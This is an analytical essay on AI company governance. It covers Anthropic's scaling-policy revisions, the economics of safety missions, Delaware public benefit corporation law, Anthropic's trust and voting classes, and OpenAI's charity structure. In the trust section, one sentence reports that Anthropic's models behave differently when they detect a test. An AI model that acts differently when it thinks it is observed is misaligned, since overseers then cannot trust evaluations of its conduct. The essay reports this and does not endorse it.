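Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It described increasingly strict sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels or ASLs, and matched them to increasingly capable models. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It has revised the policy eight times since. These are the main changes:

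| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What Anthropic tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No longer promised to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help with state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Removed sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Nothing |
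| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause, and made the strictest security a recommendation to the industry | Regular Risk Reports, public safety goals and some outside review |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | Its Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Guaranteed unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Must disclose when it redacts a public report |

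Version 2.2 has the most awkward timing. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025 and announced about a week later that it was applying that standard to a new model. Its stated reason was that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people misusing the model, and that few employees could steal it. Still, a company invites suspicion when it changes a requirement just before having to meet it, even if the new requirement is sensible.

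Version 3.0 matters most, and Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for it. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model was dangerous or safe, so crossing a threshold would not persuade anyone else to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, no company could achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The company also mentioned "heightened competition" to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

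Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, defends it differently in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says that its main purpose was to correct design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation were not very recent news. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but he expected the pressure to grow.

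This is the best argument for the change. It is also a senior insider's testimony that commercial consequences were putting pressure on the company's safety judgements. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had said that its newest model did not reach a threshold for automating research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic also dropped its commitment that, once a model crossed the old threshold, it would make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

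Critics and defenders disagree about how firm the original promise was. Every version let Anthropic revise the policy, and the 2023 text allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The 2024 version went further and allowed weaker safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Still, these earlier versions required Anthropic to wait unless it had a reason to go ahead. Version 3.0 commits it to delaying a highly capable model for safety only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon build one, or if every competitor that will soon do so has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match.

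Many people had understood the promise as binding. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold them to their commitments even if they later wanted to drop them. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. Another commenter complained that hardly anyone had mentioned money, although Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's co-founder and president, Daniela Amodei. This connection is a reason to want someone else to check his argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

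Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still answer for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz largely agrees, and credits Anthropic with admitting the change before it had to. Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred honesty about this to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

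Anthropic does well on announcing the change, except on details such as the removal of nuclear and radiological risks, for which Williams and Freund found no explanation. The founders' aims support both continuing to compete and pausing, because they wanted a careful company at the frontier but also wrote the promise to pause.

The table shows that Anthropic loosened some promises and added others, and it kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards, which sometimes block legitimate customers. But the promises it loosened could have delayed a model, while most of what it added takes staff time and perhaps causes some embarrassment. For a company that sells models, this favours revenue, even if every reason it gave was sincere.

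Karnofsky had predicted that admitting that a threshold had been met would become easier once it no longer triggered a pause, and later events give him some support. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its new threshold for accelerating AI research, judging by what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Then, on 30 November, it stopped the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This decision clearly runs against the incentive to earn revenue. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the company's latest measures as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. Until they are formalised, Anthropic can resume releases whenever it decides that its safeguards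 are good enough.

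## What a company gains from a mission to save humanity

Anthropic loses sales while it holds back new models, but a reputation for caution may win some of that money back. People who want to protect humanity may choose to work for a company that shares their aim over one that pays more. Customers may trust such a company's products, officials and journalists may listen to it, and investors may wait longer for a return. Critics sometimes treat these benefits as proof that the mission was always a sales pitch.

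### Working for less

The clearest evidence on pay comes from short online jobs. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two field experiments, in which people made real decisions without knowing they were in a study. For the first, Burbano posed as a firm on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a few cents. She asked 434 American workers for the lowest payment, between 0 and 30 cents, that they would accept for a minute of interpreting images. She then drew a payment at random and gave the job only to workers who had asked for that amount or less. This gave workers a reason to be honest, since someone who asked for 20 cents but would have worked for 10 lost the job if the payment drawn was 15.

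Most of the workers read about the firm's gifts to charity before saying how much pay they wanted. They asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents among those who read nothing about charity, a gap that chance could plausibly explain. The effect was much larger among workers with perfect ratings. They normally asked for about 7 cents more than everyone else, but only about 1 cent more if they had read about the charity programme.

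The second experiment involved a real start-up hiring people for data entry through Elance, a website for freelancers. Some of the 79 applicants read that the company wanted to have "a positive impact on the broader community and on the environment". Their average bid was $73.10, 44% below the others' average of $130.59. Part of this gap came from a few very high bids, and it fell to about $30 without the most extreme ones. The applicants who read the message were also more likely to live in Asia and less likely to live in the United States. When Burbano adjusted for location and experience, a gap of $49 remained.

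The start-up stated an aim without offering evidence for it, so a cynical employer could have made the same saving with a few sentences. Burbano's surveys in the first experiment suggest why such messages work. Workers asked for less pay if they thought the charity programme showed that the employer was trustworthy. Even a selfish person might therefore accept lower pay from a firm that seemed likely to treat her fairly. Such reassurance should matter less to an AI researcher with a detailed contract and a good lawyer.

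Nobody has run a similar experiment on the pay of frontier AI researchers, but even a small discount would be worth a lot. Anthropic's employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion when the company went public. If they had accepted 5% less stock because of its mission, the company's other owners would have saved about $12 billion.

### Cheating a generous employer

A good cause can also affect how people behave once they have the job. Burbano (2019), in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, found that a message about an employer's charitable giving made online workers more willing to do extra work. But in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, the economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni found that a social responsibility programme can also increase cheating. They employed more than 1,500 people and made cheating tempting by paying part of the wages in advance.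 According to Chicago Booth's description of the experiment, the job was to transcribe images, so a worker could take the money and do nothing, or falsely report that an image was unreadable. When the firm introduced the programme, the number of workers who shirked rose by 24%.

List and Momeni think the pattern fits *moral licensing*, the tendency to allow oneself a wrong after a good deed. The usual explanation is that the good deed reassures people that they are moral, so they find it easier to excuse the next temptation. These workers had done little good themselves beyond working for a firm that did. An engineer at an AI company might similarly feel that working to save humanity makes up for skipping a test. But the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, the workers may have thought that a firm with money to give away wouldn't chase them for a few cents.

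Psychologists also disagree about how common moral licensing is. Blanken and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who had just behaved well would behave worse than about 62% of people who had not. But published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that some studies that found little or no effect were never published. Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this in two ways, one of which reduced the estimate to 0.18 and the other to about zero.

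Attempts to replicate the best-known experiments have had mixed results. In one experiment, people who wrote about their own good qualities then gave less to charity. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* failed to reproduce this result in groups of 105, 150 and 940 people. In another, from 2001, people who had been able to show that they weren't prejudiced were then more willing to express a prejudice. Donnelly (2024) notes that Many Labs 3, a large joint project, found this effect again, but smaller. PCI RR's assessment of a more recent replication by Xiao and colleagues is titled *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect* and reaches that conclusion.

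*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a newer analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, may explain some of the disagreement. After correcting for unpublished failures, it estimates the effect at 0.51 standard deviations when other people are watching and about zero when nobody is. People may therefore rely on a good deed mainly to protect their reputation, and much less to quiet their conscience. No one has shown that companies behave similarly, but if they do, a famous mission could tempt managers to misbehave because they expect the public to forgive them.

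### Openness as a way to recruit

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman about an article on the dangers of publishing AI research. He considered a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. If safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to succeeding.

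Internal Tech Emails, which collects such documents, has the full text of the email, including a bracketed remark that sharing everything was still "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". OpenAI left out that remark when it quoted the email in the main text of its 2024 post about Musk, but included it in the copy of the message at the foot of the post.

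Sutskever had good reason to think that openness would attract researchers. Burbano cites earlier studies in which scientists accepted lower pay for the chance to do science at work. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had tightened its review of papers and was delaying some strategically sensitive ones by six months. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, thinks these restrictions may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

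The email is awkward for OpenAI, which wrote in its tax filing for the same year that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities". Researchers who joined for that reason would have wanted to know that a founder expected the sharing to stop. OpenAI did say publicly in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less. Sutskever also expressed worry about unsafe AI in the email, which he wrote privately to his co-founders. The email is therefore good evidence both that he saw openness partly as a recruiting tool and that his concern about safety was real.

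### Who wins the researchers

Anthropic has done very well in the competition for staff. According to Zeki, in 2025 it hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left. OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3, while DeepMind's ratio had fallen to about 2 by the third quarter of 2026.

Much of this difference could come from growth alone. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and DeepMind's by 27%. Suppose two companies have equally loyal staff, and each starts the year with 100 researchers and loses ten. To grow by 152%, the first must hire 162 people, or about 16 for each departure. To grow by 27%, the second must hire only 37, or fewer than four for each departure.

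Retention is a better measure of loyalty. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, tracked people the companies hired between 2021 and early 2023. Two years later, 80% of Anthropic's were still there, compared with 78% of DeepMind's, 67% of OpenAI's and 64% of Meta's, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If a mission to benefit humanity were enough to keep people, OpenAI should have kept more of them than DeepMind, a division of Google. Perhaps staff care whether they believe the mission, or perhaps they stay for other reasons, such as Anthropic being what SignalFire called "the hot new startup".

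In the summer of 2025, Meta was making enormous offers to researchers at rival companies. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused to match them because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached, and said his employees were staying anyway (OODA Loop, *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*). Loyalty to the mission was probably part of the reason, but those who stayed also kept their Anthropic shares, which later rose greatly in value, so someone who cared only about money might have made the same choice.

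Meta, which recruited aggressively with cash, hired almost as many of the people who left DeepMind as Anthropic did, and more than OpenAI. In the year to August 2026, 25% of those who left went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of money, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public.

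Recruiting people through a mission also has a drawback, because they may quit publicly if it disappoints them. Coxon joined Anthropic looking for more caution, and his resignation thread reached far more people than most advertisements do.

### Customers, officials and investors

Businesses want a model that keeps their data private, doesn't invent facts and ignores instructions hackers hide in documents. Research on controlling AI can help with all three, so some safety work improves the product. But customers pay mainly for protection against their own losses. A bank that spends $10 million a year on Claude gains very little from a test that slightly reduces the chance of a global catastrophe, because nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. Sales can therefore reward a company's reliability without rewarding the work its mission is mostly about.

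A firm stand on safety can also put customers off. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Department of War labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its S-1 of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, because customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protection. Some people will admire Anthropic more for refusing, but it offended officials who control a very large budget.

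OpenAI's mission helped it to raise money when it began as a charity. Musk and the other donors received no shares in return. A start-up that only wanted to make a profit could hardly have asked for such gifts.

It is harder to tell whether a mission makes ordinary investors patient. Anthropic told investors on the cover of its S-1 that their financial interests would not always come first, and they bought the shares anyway. They may have approved of those priorities, or they may have expected the company to grow so fast that it wouldn't matter. Mowshowitz thinks the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, the company may have judged that this willingness would appeal more to recruits than to stockholders.

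### Why a profitable mission can still be sincere

A mission to save humanity can bring a company staff, customers and money whether or not the company is sincere. These benefits therefore don't prove that the mission is a pretence, as a cynic might argue on the grounds that a greedy company would want them. Customers come back to an honest shopkeeper whether he is honest for their sake or for profit. Similarly, a founder who really believed that humanity was in danger would want the best researchers, and would have good reason to tell them about the danger.

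A company may benefit from its mission because its leaders sincerely believe in it. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that real commitments can be profitable because they are hard to fake. Researchers who work with a company's leaders every day have a good chance of noticing if the leaders don't believe what they say. Sincere leaders may therefore keep researchers who would leave if they thought the mission was a pretense.

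The benefits make it harder to judge a company's sincerity from its mission statement. Suppose 100 people found AI companies, and 20 of them sincerely want to protect humanity and say so. If saying so brought no advantage, the other 80 might not bother, and every company with such a mission would be sincere. If it helped with hiring, 60 of the 80 might say it too, and only a quarter of the companies with the mission would be sincere. The original 20 would be no less sincere, but outsiders could no longer identify them by their mission statements.

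An observer can learn little about a company's sincerity from actions that make money anyway. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or cynical, and then sees it publish safety research that helps with recruitment. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of cynical ones would do this, the chance that the company is sincere rises only from 50% to 53%. The observer could learn much more from an action that cost the company money. Anthropic's reliable models and published research are both good for business, so neither its defenders nor its critics can prove much about its sincerity by pointing to them.

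Knowing which parts of a mission benefit a company helps predict which parts it would drop if it were cynical. Such a company would share its research while that attracted scientists and stop when secrecy became more useful. OpenAI did become more secretive, as Sutskever had expected. He had given safety as the reason, but secrecy later also protected the company's products from competitors, so the change fits both a sincere company and a cynical one.

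## Public benefit corporations and Anthropic's trust

A company's sincerity would matter less if the law made sincere and cynical companies behave alike. Anthropic's founders chose two legal safeguards that might partly have this effect. They made the company a public benefit corporation (PBC) and gave a trust the power to elect some of its directors.

### What Delaware law requires

Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, has allowed PBCs since 2013. A PBC names a specific public benefit in its charter, and its directors must balance that benefit with stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Since the law sets no weights, directors could refuse to release the imagined model that earned $10 billion and cost the public $100 billion in expected harm, but they could probably also release it after carefully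 considering both figures.

A legal safe harbour would protect the directors. It shields a decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A critic therefore has to show that the decision was close to absurd, which is much harder than showing that the board struck a bad balance. Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions, so a founder with $20 billion in stock can normally vote on whether to sell a dangerous product.

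At least every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement about how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The directors set the objectives and standards, report the facts and assess the company's success. Unless the charter requires it, they don't have to publish the statement, have it audited or use a third-party standard. A listed company would struggle to keep the statement secret, but publication wouldn't make the assessment independent.

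Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's price in early December 2026, $2 million bought about 17,000 shares, so many investors and employees could meet the threshold. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the duty, because directors owe them no duty merely for having an interest in the public benefit. This applies to Anthropic even though its charter commits it to the long-term benefit of humanity. Someone injured by a model can still sue under ordinary law. A state attorney general supervises charities, but the PBC statute gives no official a similar job.

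### Craigslist, Twitter and a student lender

Directors of an ordinary corporation have much less freedom, as craigslist's founder, Craig Newmark, learned in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). He and his chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, ran a website of mostly free classified ads and had little interest in making more money from it. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004 and later launched a competing site. They responded with a "poison pill", a plan to issue cheap new shares to the other owners if eBay bought more stock or sold a large block to someone else. They said they were protecting craigslist's culture of public service.

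The Delaware judge, William Chandler, admired their wish to serve communities but struck the plan down. He ruled that because they had chosen a for-profit company and taken eBay as an investor, they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders.

The sale of Twitter followed similar rules. Musk offered $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. Twitter's directors first adopted a poison pill, then accepted the offer. When Musk tried to back out, they sued to make him buy. The example Gadinis gave Ortutay simplifies the law a little, since ordinary directors may refuse a bid they think is too low. Chandler let the directors of Airgas, an industrial gas company, refuse one in 2011. But directors may not turn down a better price merely because they think the buyer would be bad for the public. When they sell control, they must get the best price reasonably available, a duty known as *Revlon*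 after a 1986 case.

Nobody knew for certain whether that duty applied to PBCs until July 2026, when a Delaware court decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression* explains that MPower Financing, a lender to international students, was running out of cash and raised money from two existing investors on terms that could increase their ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. The court held that PBC directors have no duty to get the best price, and it dismissed the claims under the safe harbour.

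Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that informed and disinterested boards should have "significant protection and flexibility". Their law firm, Wilson Sonsini, advised Anthropic on its share offering. On their reading, the directors of a PBC could have turned Musk down or sold to him at a lower price.

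It took 13 years for a Delaware court to rule on the duties of PBC directors, and the investors who brought the lawsuit mainly complained about the financial terms. Nobody asked the court to decide whether MPower had neglected its students.

### What studies of PBCs have found

Most research on PBCs concerns their charters, reports and investors. In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon studied the stated purposes of the most economically important PBCs and found most of these purposes too vague and aspirational to have much legal force. Anthropic's purpose has the same problem. In the 2021 version, which Willison quotes, the company promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The later wording, about humanity's long-term benefit, is shorter but no easier to test.

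Reporting has also been poor. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten early benefit corporations had complied in states that, unlike Delaware, required them to publish a report every year. These were mostly small companies under new laws, and a listed company with securities lawyers will almost certainly send its statement on time. But the low rate suggests that nobody was checking.

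Investors don't seem to mind the public benefit corporation (PBC) form. Michael Dorff and two colleagues found in *The Future or Fancy?* (2021) that the investors in nearly 300 PBCs included ordinary venture capital firms. They may think a public purpose is good for business, or they may expect it to change very little. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen PBCs that have listed their shares or plan to soon, so there is still little stock-market evidence.

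It is hard to find out whether becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) changes what a company does, because the companies that choose the form probably cared more about their public purpose to begin with. If a study found that PBCs treat workers better, the cause could be the founders' attitudes rather than the legal form.

A company can also stop being a PBC. Since 2020 Delaware has let a simple majority of the voting stock approve the change, unless the charter requires a larger majority. Musk's xAI started as a benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped that status by May 2024. The company did not announce the change, and the public learned of it from CNBC more than a year later.

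### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic added the trust because a PBC's stockholders normally elect its whole board, and directors who want to keep their seats have reason to please the stockholders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees, whose power to elect directors grew in stages as time passed and the company raised money.

The company set out its present structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), where it calls the arrangement "novel". It has five classes of stock:

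| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and a public benefit fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company the seven founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
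| T | One share, held by the trust | Elects and removes the "Class T" directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that each founder also has about 240 million Class A shares. Together the seven founders own about a tenth of the company, but the Class F share alone gives them a majority of the general vote. Issuing more stock can't dilute that majority, and the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that their votes would rarely change a result.

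A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so four people can now decide a general stockholder vote. If only three founders stayed, two would be enough. If the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

As Anthropic says, Class T directors make up a majority of its seven-member board, but the trust can't freely choose a majority. Ortutay explains that the trust elects three directors directly and stockholders elect another three, with the founders holding 50.1% of the stockholder votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

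Stock exchanges normally expect independent directors to choose board candidates. Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies", in which one person or group has more than half the votes for directors, and Anthropic is one because of the Class F share. The founders' voting majority therefore also makes it easier for them to keep a say in choosing the trust's fourth director.

Even before the listing, the trust's appointees held a board majority only briefly. The business ethicist Kingston notes that Anthropic announced the majority in April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another trust appointee resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that his seat was still empty in early October, leaving three trust appointees and three other directors, with Dario Amodei able to break ties as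 chief executive.

The trustees are distinguished. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed. None of the four made his name in AI safety, which Anthropic lists among the trust's fields of expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

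### Switching off the trust

Before the listing, a large enough majority of stockholders could dismiss the trustees. Anthropic calls this power a "failsafe", while Fried and Reiter (2026) call it a "kill switch" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter noted that its full details were not public. The certificate of incorporation did not contain this provision, so loops concluded that it had to be in the trust's agreement, which was unpublished.

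Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders to now overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the power to switch off the trust has moved largely from investors to the people who run and staff the company. That protects the trust from a hedge fund that wants faster growth, but gives it less protection from management, whose decisions it is supposed to check.

The balance would change if the founders left. The Class F share can lapse, but the Class T share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. So the trust is probably a better safeguard against future managers than against the present ones.

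### If the trustees want a model withdrawn

Suppose Anthropic sells a model that brings in $10 billion a year, and the trustees come to think that it is too dangerous to sell. The chief executive disagrees and refuses to withdraw it. The trustees could try the following:

1. **Gather evidence.** They can request an outside review under the Responsible Scaling Policy. The charter in force in October also required Anthropic to warn them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But they mostly depend on what the company knows and tells them. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's arrangements. Anthropic has told investors that its models behave differently when they detect a test and that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment.

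2. **Advise management.** The chief executive can ignore them. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the S-1 gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy.

3. **Take it to the board.** A Delaware board can overrule or dismiss a chief executive, so four votes out of seven should be enough to withdraw the model. But the directors whom the trust elected don't have to follow its instructions. They must do their own balancing, and might decide that the model should stay on sale.

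4. **Replace their own directors.** If one of the three hesitates, the trustees can remove that director and elect someone who agrees with them. This secures three votes.

5. **Win over the seventh director.** The trustees can't install an ally without the nominating committee's consent. If the seventh director supports management, they lose by four votes to three. An empty seat doesn't help them, because a tied vote doesn't withdraw anything.

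6. **Go to court.** The trust owns one unlisted share out of more than 17 billion, so it almost certainly can't meet the threshold for a suit over balancing. A sympathetic stockholder with $2 million in shares could sue, but would then have to get past the safe harbour.

7. **Go public.** Trustees and directors can resign. If a director leaves a listed company over a disagreement about how it is run, the company has to disclose this, and the news would alarm customers, staff and regulators.

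The trust can win if it persuades one director whom the founders have accepted. The founders could still ask employees to help overrule the trust. The employees own shares, so it would hurt them financially if the company withdrew a popular model. The public resignations of 2026 suggest that some would support the trustees anyway.

Withdrawing the model is easier if the founders want to do it and the investors object. The investors can't outvote the Class F share or replace the trust's directors, and the safe harbour would probably defeat a lawsuit. Anthropic's structure therefore protects the founders from investors much better than it protects the public from the founders.

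### The case for the structure

Many of the structure's defenders would say this is its purpose. They trust the founders more than the stock market and want them to be able to turn down money. In their letter to investors, the founders wrote that Anthropic had held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Managers who feared a takeover or a stockholder revolt would find such a decision harder. But the trust appears to deserve little credit, since the founders made the decision themselves.

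A protected board can also be patient. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can more easily demand extra votes, which may explain much of the gap. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that founders with extra votes usually ruin their investors.

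The trust's most distinctive advantage is its independence. Trustees gain nothing when the share price rises, so they are more believable when they say a model is safe than an executive whose fortune depends on selling it. Anthropic would find it awkward to ignore their objections to a release, even where it had the legal right to. Gadinis told Ortutay that the openness expected of a listed company could be as powerful an incentive as anything in its corporate structure.

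### Trustees who do too little or too much

Critics mostly expect the trustees to give way to pressure for profit. Tallarita, writing about OpenAI in 2023, predicted that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI companies need so much money from investors. According to Fried and Reiter's summary of *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025), employees with shares become "superstakeholders" who care more about profit than about the social mission, and a drift towards profit may be "inevitable".

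Anthropic has weakened one of these pressures, since its public investors can no longer outvote the founders. Employees are a more serious problem because they can leave, and at Anthropic they also have special votes. But "inevitable" is too strong. Its pause on releasing new frontier models in November 2026 went against its employees' financial interests, and they seem to have accepted it, though a longer or more expensive pause would be a harder test.

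*High Tech, Low Voice*, Tallarita's work on unequal voting rights, raises another problem, which is that extra votes can shield founders from stockholders who want a company to behave better as well as from those who want more profit. If Anthropic's public stockholders ever thought the founders were being reckless, they couldn't outvote them.

The arrangement then depends on a few people's judgement. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, calling the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which may have preserved the mission or made the trustees less independent. Frazier had also seen no explicit requirement that a decision about a dangerous model be left to the board.

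Fried and Reiter worry that trustees may do too much. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000 after agreeing to an independent board that could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 that board announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and American states sold Unilever shares. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the board had tried to prevent.

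Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value in the months after the announcement. The dispute can't explain the whole loss, because Unilever also made an unpopular bid for a consumer health business in January 2022. Fried, who has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes he studies, told Gioino that a kill switch makes guardians back off before they do too much damage. Fried and Reiter accept that it also makes guardians more likely to do too little.

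The only two examples given of guardians whom investors couldn't dismiss come from Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, which is very little evidence for a general rule. An ice cream company's board also faces a different choice from trustees who think a product could kill people, and who might reasonably accept a large loss to prevent those deaths.

A modest change would let the trust choose the seventh director without the founders' consent. The trustees could then form a board majority to withdraw a model, though the founders and employees might still overrule them. Anthropic's investors would face more of the risk that Fried and Reiter describe, but the trust would have the control over the board that its nominal majority suggests.

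## A charity in control of a company: OpenAI

OpenAI's founders attached a business to a charity, and the charity still appoints every director of the company. In principle, this should protect the public better than Anthropic's structure, in which the founders attached a trust to a business, because a charity has no owners who could profit if it neglected its purpose, and a state official can take it to court for doing so.

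### Why people trust nonprofits

Nonprofits can't pay out profits to the people who control them. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained why donors and customers might want this restriction. Someone who gives $100 to feed famine victims abroad cannot check how much food arrives. If the organisation had owners, they could send less food and keep the difference. Hansmann expected people to prefer nonprofits where they couldn't judge what they were paying for, as with nursing homes or day care for small children. AI safety fits this description well because outsiders can rarely see how carefully a company tests its models.

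The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer modeled this idea in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001). Suppose the director of a nursing home can save $100 by serving worse food once families have paid, and that the guilt and the risk to his reputation would bother him as much as losing $60. If he owns the home, he keeps the $100 and comes out $40 ahead. If the home is a nonprofit, he can only spend the savings on something like a nicer office, worth, say, $50 to him. He would then be $10 worse off, so he serves the good food. Families can therefore trust him more if he runs a nonprofit, and may pay more, so even a selfish founder might choose to run one.

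The protection weakens as the sums grow. If the director could save $1,000 by serving the worse food, and the nicer office were worth $500 to him, he would do it in the nonprofit too. Unlike the nursing home, OpenAI also has investors and staff who own shares in a company below the charity. The restriction doesn't bind them, so they can become very rich.

### What foundations do with the companies they own

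Charitable foundations have long controlled large businesses in Denmark, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of the company's capital but 77% of the votes.

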